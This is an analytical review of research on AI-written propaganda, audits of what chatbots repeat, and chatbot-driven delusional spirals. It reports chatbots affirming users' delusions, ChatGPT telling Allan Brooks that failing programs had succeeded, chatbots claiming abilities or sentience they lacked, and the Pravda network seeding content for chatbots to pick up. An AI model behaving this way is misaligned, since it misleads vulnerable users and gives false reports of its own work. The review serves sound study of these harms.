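Some of the posts that recommenders rank come from governments or political groups that hide who they are, and language models now write part of this propaganda. Researchers have good evidence on whether generated propaganda persuades readers, one detailed case on whether it lets a campaign publish more, and almost no evidence on whether any campaign has changed what a population believes.

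### GPT-3 against real propagandists

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. For each article, they had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write three new versions, giving it a sentence or two stating the original's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six subjects and said whether they agreed with the main claims. As a control, they also rated the claims on the other four subjects without reading anything.

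| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each subject, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3 on its own had more than four fifths of the effect of the real propaganda, and a little human help closed most of the gap. The last row probably overstates the effect, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the survey results, so some will have ranked highest by luck. A propagandist would also have to test articles on readers to find the best ones.

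The claims behind the 19-point rise in agreement were not all clearly false. One was that the United States faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack, but another, that Western sanctions caused shortages of medical supplies in Syria, is at least arguable. People answered straight after reading and then learned that the articles came from propaganda sources, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would have lasted.

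*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes another experiment, which tested more directly whether people recognise falsehoods by asking 697 people to judge whether tweets were true. They were slightly better at recognising false tweets written by humans (a score of 0.92) than false tweets written by GPT-3 (0.89).

Later models persuade better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from a large body of experiments that AI is at least as persuasive as non-experts and can match experts in writing static text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now also beats experts in conversation. These findings concern persuasion in general, and none of the experiments described here repeats Goldstein and colleagues' comparison using a model from 2025 or 2026. But GPT-3's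 text was already nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, so writing quality probably doesn't limit campaigns today.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real campaign before and after it adopted a language model. DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It planted more than a dozen invented stories among its ordinary news, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated the site's claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

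Wack and colleagues dated the switch by collecting nearly every post and searching for the same wording elsewhere. Until 20 September 2023, the articles were copied word for word from a few outlets, with DC Weekly's name replacing the original outlet's. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere the same day. One of the first new articles included a leftover notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

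Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase.

They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure doesn't quite show this. Software estimated what share p of each article concerned each of 28 topics, and they calculated

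entropy = −Σ p × log p, summing over topics.

With natural logarithms, an article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, because each article is scored separately, the average measures how mixed the topics were within articles, and a site that ran single-topic articles on all 28 topics would score 0.

A separate analysis found that articles mentioned guns and crime more often after the switch, even after accounting for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The site had also changed its sources, from mostly The Gateway Pundit and RT to mostly Fox News and Russian state media. The language model may have made this change possible, because it could translate Russian articles and add a slant to mainstream ones. Notes that the operators forgot to delete show that they asked the model for a cynical tone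 about NATO and a negative view of Democrats.

A test with 880 Americans used 20 DC Weekly articles about the invasion of Ukraine, half from before the switch and half from after it. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible whichever set they read.

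The campaign therefore published more without becoming detectably less persuasive, although Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. Publishing 2.4 times as many articles doesn't mean it published 2.4 times as many falsehoods, because the AI mostly rewrote other outlets' news. Those rewrites made the invented stories published alongside them look more respectable. Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people believed the yacht story, and those who repeated it may have believed it, doubted it or found it useful.

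### Large operations, small audiences

The clearest measurement of a campaign's effect on a population predates generative AI. A large Twitter operation run by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) recount in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*.

The main sources on campaigns that use AI are reports by the companies whose models the operators misused. Staff at these companies can see what the operators typed and often find the resulting posts, but they can't see what readers concluded from them.

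OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, while the other attacked US tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no engagement, and it saw no sign that they had spread beyond the fake accounts. The plainest falsehood in the posts on electricity was the identity of the posters. These posts linked to genuine news reports, so even a reader they persuaded might not have come to believe anything false about electricity prices. A connected network also spread a false story that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, but none of those posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

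OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate effort, in which Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Typical posts drew few views. Telegram channels linked to the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but those followers may not all have been real people or believed what they read.

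OpenAI called a Chinese law-enforcement operation "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) reports that its tactics included running thousands of fake accounts. Both articles describe the effort behind the operation, but neither reports whether it changed people's beliefs.

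These reports can't show how well generated propaganda works, because companies can describe only the campaigns they catch. OpenAI notes that China's covert operators favour Chinese models run on their own computers, where an American company can't watch them. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic cautions that its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. OpenAI was also a target of one of the campaigns it described, so it isn't a disinterested source.

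Some generated propaganda isn't meant to deceive. In interviews for a different study, also called *Generative Propaganda*, creators in India said they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

### How repetition could add up

A campaign of weak posts might still matter if the same people kept seeing its claims. Kidd and Birhane's argument drew partly on the finding that repetition makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the 1977 experiment in which Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the effect. College students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session.

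The usual explanation for why repetition makes claims more believable is fluency, the ease of taking in information. A claim is easier to read the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This shortcut is often sensible, since a claim may be familiar because several good sources have made it, but it fails when one source has repeated itself. Even people who accept climate science find sceptical claims more believable after seeing them repeated, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*.

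*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small studies, which tend to report larger effects, repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 SD. The effect was 0.17 SD for news headlines, which resemble propaganda more than trivia statements do, but the true value could be close to zero or twice as large.

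Several features of the effect would suit a propagandist:

- It can last. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found it a month after people first saw a statement.
- It grows with further repetition. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times.
- It doesn't seem to need identical wording, although only 16 of the 366 estimates that Ye and colleagues combined came from reworded statements.

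Defences against the effect of repetition seem to work best when people first see a statement. If they learned at that point that it was false, for example through feedback or because its source was unreliable, repetition made them believe it slightly less. Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first read it reduced the increase in belief from repetition to 0.10 SD, which could be chance. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

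Extra output can increase repetition faster than it increases reach. Suppose that people see an average of m posts making a certain claim, and that chance alone decides who sees each one. The share who see at least two is then

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

If m is 0.1, about 0.5% of people see the claim repeated. If the campaign publishes 2.4 times as much, as DC Weekly did, and each post reaches as many people as before, m becomes 0.24 and about 2.5% of people see the claim repeated, five times as many. Exposure is far less even in real audiences. In the 2016 operation, most of the extra posts would have gone to the 1% of users who were already seeing the campaign's posts.

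### A test with paraphrased posts

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested the effects of repetition using generated text. They collected posts that many Twitter accounts had copied word for word in two American disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other that a powerful elite was exploiting COVID-19 for profit and power. They then used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the posts. In mid-2024, 1,200 people read a set of posts on each subject. Seven of every ten posts were identical repetitions for one group and paraphrased repetitions for another, while a control group saw other posts.

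Repetition did not detectably increase belief. Paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29) and belief in the broader narrative by 0.02. They did make the false narrative seem more widely supported, though the true increase could have been close to zero. Identical posts had about two thirds as much effect on perceived support, too little to distinguish from chance. There was also no detectable difference between the two kinds of repetition, so the experiment doesn't show that paraphrasing works better.

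Dash and colleagues think their design may have hidden an effect on belief. In most illusory truth experiments, people judge a mixture of old and new statements, so the familiar ones feel easier to process. In this study, each person judged only the repeated message on a given subject. The experiment also took place in one sitting, and both stories had been notorious for years. On the other hand, few real feeds would devote seven posts in ten to one message. Belief in the exact claim rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, but this comparison was unplanned and only just reached significance.

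Paraphrasing had clearer practical advantages. Identical posts made people less willing to share the message, while paraphrased ones had no detectable effect on sharing. Five automated detectors were also poor at telling the AI's election posts from the human originals, with average scores of 51 to 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Fake majorities

People's estimates of public support are also beliefs, and a campaign could benefit from raising them without convincing anyone of its main claim. Brady and colleagues showed that a selection of real posts can distort people's idea of what a network is like, and fake accounts could do the same by posting as people who don't exist. However, Dash and colleagues did not compare people's estimates with the true level of support, so the estimates may not have become less accurate.

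Campaigns have tried to fake public opinion. In an operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash, according to The Diplomat (2025). WDBO reports that Anthropic found groups that created hundreds of accounts resembling ordinary people and used them to push the same political view over a week. Neither report shows whether anyone who saw the posts misjudged what the public thought.

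*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes a discontinued research project that ran 34 covert AI accounts in a live debating forum. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in four months, tailored to users' apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The paper analyses the accounts' tactics but does not measure whether they created a false impression of majority opinion.

Schroeder and colleagues warn of a more advanced threat, the malicious AI swarm. Its agents would keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. They could plant the same message in many communities in different words, making it look as though people who normally disagree had independently reached the same view. Schroeder and colleagues say the risk depends partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI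 Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from fake personas that humans largely direct. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's June report are closer to human-directed personas, since their operators ordered comments in batches.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) gives the warning some support. In its experiment, AI agents with no special role changed the shared expressions that human groups settled on. People resisted expressions they took to be AI-generated, but less so in the groups that converged most strongly. Shared expressions are neither true nor false, though, so the result concerns social influence rather than false belief.

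Some propaganda seems aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of little-visited websites.

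## Audits of what deployed chatbots say

Researchers can audit chatbots to find out whether they repeat propaganda planted for them. In an audit, researchers ask several chatbots a fixed set of questions, have people or another language model score the answers, and repeat the test later to look for changes. This measures the errors that users would meet if they asked the same questions, but not how many people ask them or whether anyone believes the answers.

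### News questions from 22 broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC carried out one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of four chatbots in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called a problem significant if it materially affected the quality they were judging. For accuracy, that meant errors that could materially mislead a reader.

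By this standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

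Gemini did worst overall but made the fewest significant factual errors. Its poor result comes mostly from sourcing, where an answer failed if it gave no direct source. Such an answer is harder to check but may be entirely true. The 20% of answers that contained significant inaccuracies or misquotations are a better guide to how often the answers could create a false belief. The 14% that lacked necessary context also matter, since omissions can mislead too.

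In other audits, too, the headline failure rate is higher than the rate of factual errors. In a 2026 test by the company Forum AI, 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because chatbots use their journalism and may draw readers away from it. They also told the chatbots to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, an instruction ordinary users seldom give.

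The BBC had run a smaller audit six months earlier, and the share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. But the first round used paid versions of some chatbots and probably included more fast-moving stories, on which chatbots do badly, so the real change could be larger or smaller. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although companies had by then replaced the models tested.

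### Questions built on false claims

NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites' reliability, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. In each round it takes ten false claims from the news and asks about each one neutrally, in a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots repeated the claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026.

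The near doubling occurred partly because the chatbots had started to search the web and stopped refusing questions. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose less steeply, from 26% to 35%. If every remaining answer was a correct rebuttal, rebuttals also rose, from 51% to 65% of all questions.

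Comparisons between chatbots are less reliable, because each one answers only 30 questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the two lowest error rates in August 2025 were 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, a difference of two answers. The claims tested also change with the news, so error rates can rise from one round to the next just because the new claims are harder to check.

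Because of the prompts NewsGuard chose, these rates are the results of a stress test and don't measure how often chatbots mislead people who ask about whatever interests them. They also lack a comparison with what people would find otherwise. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes one. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

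The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR also compared how often chatbots left a story unchallenged with how often the only relevant results on the first page of a search repeated it. Chatbots failed this way less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, though Google's did much better than Microsoft Bing's.

Scoring such answers involves judgement. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that never ran it. Six paragraphs later, it noted that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as debunking. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare.

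Publishing the questions can also spoil them for later audits. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company, and Google said it had updated some responses. Asking the same questions again would show an improvement even if the weakness that caused the failures remained.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

In 2024 the Pravda network's roughly 150 websites published more than 3.6 million articles copied from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to target chatbots, a tactic known as large language model (LLM) grooming.

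In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers to questions about 15 false stories. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues gave four chatbots 13 prompts in each of four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. The researchers attribute such answers to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about, leaving a chatbot's search to find whatever other material exists.

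Their evidence is the pattern of links to Pravda sites. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the reported counts give these rates:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers that linked to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on broad claims that news media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 on details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

An audit made up entirely of broad questions would have found no problem, while one made up of obscure questions would have found links in one answer out of eight. For users, what matters is how often they ask each kind:

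share of answers affected = Σ share of questions of each kind × rate for that kind

If 1% of questions about the war were as narrow as those in the last two rows, about 0.1% of answers would link to a Pravda site. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the true share.

But question choice does not explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate on those prompts would be 13%. Scoring may explain some of the rest, since Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted answers as false if they mentioned a false claim to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots and used prompts meant to get around safety filters. With only 13 prompts, the smaller study could have missed subjects on which chatbots do worse.

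Data voids and deliberate grooming can both be true explanations, and Lawfare treats both as at work. A propagandist gains most by publishing where nobody else has, so links confined to obscure subjects could mean that grooming works only there. The links mostly show what a chatbot found in a live search, whereas a false claim absorbed in training could appear without any link. Whether the cause is a void or a campaign, the user reads the same false answer, but the remedies differ. Reliable reporting on a neglected subject would fill a void, and it might also dilute a campaign.

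A chatbot can link to a propaganda site without endorsing it. Only four of the 34 answers with such links used them to support a false claim. About ten others presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which could lead readers to wrongly conclude that the facts are in dispute, even though the chatbot never asserted the false claim.

### Candidates who write for chatbots

American candidates have found it easy to influence what chatbots say about subjects with little coverage. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that chatbots could give only basic information about Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature. After Lloyd published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, the chatbots connected his personal history with his policy goals. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for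 AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines, technology chief of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that supports new candidates, said that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them.

This may leave voters who ask about Lloyd better informed than before, if everything on his page is true. But a candidate's own account leaves out whatever is unflattering, and in a small race there may be no newspaper coverage to supply it. The chatbot would then mislead voters in the candidate's favor by omission, even though no one instructed it to. Audits with questions about presidents and wars would not detect this. Users were also most likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in these obscure contests.

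### The same false claim fifty times

In most audits, researchers ask each question once, in a new chat. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona instead tested how seven models respond when a user repeats a false claim (*Scientific Reports*, described in Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and sent each one to each model 50 times in a single conversation. People who didn't know which model had answered judged whether each reply affirmed the claim.

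Each model gave 5,000 replies, and the share that affirmed a statement ranged from 0.08% (four replies) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for ChatGPT 3.5. The share was 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and below 1.5% for the others. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements the first time it saw them and 18 by the fiftieth, so a test that stopped after one question would have missed most of the problem. In some conversations the model alternated between agreeing and disagreeing, so what a user took away could depend on when they stopped.

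The researchers also showed the models their own false replies in fresh conversations. Most models corrected most of their false replies, but Claude corrected none of its four. Four replies are too few to judge its ability to correct itself, though the result suggests that repetition was not the only cause of those errors, since they persisted without it.

These models are all old, and most of the statements were easy to recognise as false. The newer GPT-5.4-mini gave way far more often in Naveed and Fain's test, though that test used a much harder quiz. Obscure statements made up 18% of Rodriguez and colleagues' prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations. Low rates on obvious falsehoods are therefore poor evidence of how chatbots respond on subjects where the truth is less obvious and users are more likely to hold a mistaken belief.

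### One instruction, many users

A chatbot's operator can change its answers for every user at once. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is a campaign to exterminate the country's white people, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI, which ran Grok, said that an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's instructions.

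Users noticed within hours because the replies were out of place. A subtler instruction, like the one in Velez and colleagues' covert experiment, would have been harder to spot. A quarterly audit could easily miss a change that lasts a day, and an audit limited to elections might miss a slant on South Africa.

The episode shows how widely one instruction can spread a claim, but nobody measured whether the replies changed what users believed. Some replies described the claim as disputed, and replies this strange may have made people trust Grok less.

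### Telling a slant from scattered mistakes

An overall error rate can't show whether errors are systematic. Two chatbots may each get 20 out of 100 answers wrong, but one's errors may be unrelated while the other's all favour the same government.

Auditors can check how consistent a chatbot is by asking it the same question in separate sessions. Alyukov and colleagues found that answers from separate sessions differed on whether they supported a false claim 3 to 4% of the time for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, and 17% of the time for Gemini. An error that appears in every session reaches everyone who asks the question, but when it appears in only some sessions, whether a user is misled depends partly on chance.

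Auditors can also check whether the same error appears under different wordings, languages or systems. In the EBU audit, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope in at least one test, weeks after the election of Leo XIV. Copilot did so while also giving the date of Francis's death. Errors of this kind repeat facts that used to be true, which points to old training data or old sources. Grok suddenly brought up the same political subject in answers to unrelated questions, which pointed to a different cause.

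The direction of errors is the hardest of these patterns to test, and many audits can't detect it. If every question concerns a false claim that helps Russia, every error will favour Russia, even if the chatbot would accept false claims that help Ukraine just as often. A fair test needs matched false claims favouring each side. Suppose such a test produced 20 errors, 16 of which favoured one side. If each error were independent and equally likely to favour either side, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

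Researchers can also ask the same questions in different languages. NPR describes a study in *Nature* which found that models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, and that the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. The slant was consistent across many prompts and probably reflects what those governments allow people to publish. A favourable answer can still be accurate, so showing that the slant misinforms Chinese speakers would also require checking the answers against the facts.

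## Chat logs and case reports of delusional spirals

In audits, researchers type false claims they don't believe into chatbots and record the answers. Most evidence about users who do believe such claims comes from delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false belief while the chatbot affirms it. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues showed that sycophancy could be enough to cause such a spiral. Real cases are harder to interpret because they have no control group.

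### Two documented cases

Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe that he lived in a false universe, had no history of mental illness that might explain the belief. ChatGPT told him that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up, according to excerpts in Longreads (2025). eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* recounts that it called ketamine a "temporary pattern liberator" and, when he asked whether he could fly if he thought hard enough, told him that he could. When Torres eventually confronted the chatbot, it replied that it had manipulated him, had done the same to 12 other people, and was now undergoing a "moral reformation". A chatbot can't normally see other users' conversations, so this confession was probably also invented. Torres took it seriously, and when the story appeared in June 2025 he believed that he had to protect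 ChatGPT's morality.

The case of Allan Brooks is better documented, because he gave The New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's report. In May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed too flat, and ChatGPT called this remark "incredibly insightful". Over the next 21 days he spent 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the internet's encryption and power a levitation machine.

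ChatGPT wrote programs to test the idea and reported success even though they made little progress. It urged Brooks to warn security agencies. When almost nobody answered, it told him this was because his findings were so serious. He asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it reassured him every time.

The continued silence made him doubt, according to Michigan Public (2026). He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. After a long argument, ChatGPT conceded. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, and in February 2026 his case joined a group of others in a California court, according to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (*Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*).

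Gemini helped because it had not taken part in the conversation. When the newspaper's reporters gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from the middle of Brooks's chats and asked them to continue, both confirmed his supposed breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had. His case therefore supports Ghosh and colleagues' advice to ask again in a separate chat. But a separate chat may not help if the chatbot has access to earlier ones.

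### What the case counts can show

Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded the support group now called the Human Line Project for people who had been through such spirals. It had gathered 414 documented cases by the time the BBC's Stephanie Hégerty reported on the subject, according to an undated article by Audience Intelligence. Other counts are much lower. Fortune (2025) cited an estimate of at least 17 reported cases in October 2025. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, The Decoder reports.

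None of these numbers is a rate, so they can't show how many psychotic episodes chatbots cause. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so about 140,000 of them would have one each year even if chatbots had no effect. A few hundred reports would therefore be unsurprising whether chatbots had caused no episodes or had caused tens of thousands and most of the people affected had never contacted a support group.

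Self-reports also favour people who recovered, because people must conclude that a belief was false before they ask for help with it. The exception is when a relative asks for them. People who still believe what a chatbot told them matter most to a study of lasting false beliefs, but they are the least likely to come forward.

### What the chatbots did

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined complete chat logs instead of recollections. They collected the logs from the Human Line Project and through a survey that sought people psychologically harmed by chatbots. After excluding logs that showed no sign of delusion, weren't in English or couldn't be processed, they had 391,562 messages from 19 people. Of the messages whose model they could identify, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o.

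About half of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half the idea that the chatbot was conscious. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as "endorses a delusion". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. Human raters then checked 560 of these judgements, 20 for each code. The table shows the most common chatbot behaviours. Its middle column averages the rates of the 19 people, so the two who supplied nearly half of all the messages don't dominate the result.

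| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Model's positive labels that most human raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user's views | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Raised mystical themes or themes of awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities that it lacked | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarised the user's words back to them | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
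| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The last column shows that some of these figures are much more credible than others. Raters usually agreed with the model's labels for affirmation and sentience, but they rejected most of its labels for grand significance, so the true rate of grand significance could be far below 37.5%. They also disagreed with one another about when that label applied.

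Chatbots dismissed evidence against the user's view in only about 3% of their messages, but a few such messages can matter a great deal. When one user shared articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted their belief, the chatbot explained them away.

Some behaviours were associated with longer conversations. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same point. Moore and colleagues suggest that such talk may keep people chatting, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to start it.

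A larger problem is that the study had no ordinary conversations for comparison. Affirmation appeared in 65% of messages, but it may be just as common in harmless chats, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that all the models they tested mostly argue for the user's side. If so, affirmation alone can't explain why these 19 people spiralled.

### Influence in both directions

*The Dynamics of Delusion* used the same logs to study who was influencing whom. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. The higher rate doesn't show that chatbots were more prone to endorse delusions or that they led users into them, because their messages tend to be longer and so have more chances to contain an endorsement. In Brooks's chats, the chatbot wrote a million words and he wrote 90,000.

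The researchers' statistical model treats every endorsement as a push that makes later endorsements more likely and then fades. It keeps four running totals: the chatbot's influence on the user, the user's on the chatbot, and the influence of each on its own later messages. An endorsement adds to the relevant totals, and each total shrinks by a fixed proportion with every new message from the party it influences. If endorsements arrive faster than their effects fade, the total builds up. The prediction for a user's next message is then

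log-odds of endorsing a delusion = user's baseline + a × chatbot's recent endorsements + b × user's own recent endorsements

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and "recent endorsements" are the faded totals. The model's a and b are estimated from the chat logs, and a matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

| Influence | Strength of a new endorsement (log-odds) | Messages until half of it has faded | Average contribution (log-odds) |
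|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. When the chatbot endorsed a delusion, the effect on its own later messages faded slowly. At these rates, a chatbot that endorsed a delusion in every message would influence its later messages about four times as much as a single endorsement would. A user who did the same would influence the chatbot only about 30% more than a single message would. On average, the chatbot's earlier endorsements roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again.

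A plausible mechanism for that result is that a chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes. The result also fits what happened when reporters had Claude and Gemini continue Brooks's chats from the middle. Most people who discuss spirals blame sycophancy, but a chatbot might also keep a delusion going by staying consistent with what it has already said.

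To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, the researchers refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user. The standard measure of how much better the full model fitted was 2,988, and it would be expected to be about 3 if the path added nothing. So the chatbot's earlier messages clearly helped predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

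However, prediction doesn't establish causation. If the conversation turned to a secret mission, both the user and the chatbot would endorse delusional ideas more often while the topic lasted, even if neither was persuading the other. Labelling errors could also distort the model's estimates. Suppose a user hints at a new delusion and the labelling software misses it. The chatbot endorses the idea, and the user then states it openly. The model's estimate of the chatbot's influence would rise, even though the chatbot had only repeated what the user already thought.

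The labels also cover only what people wrote and don't measure how firmly they believed it. Everyone in the sample had shown signs of delusion, so the estimates may not apply to other users. The comparison is good evidence against the simplest version of the view that chatbots only echo their users, but it can't replace an experiment. An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical.

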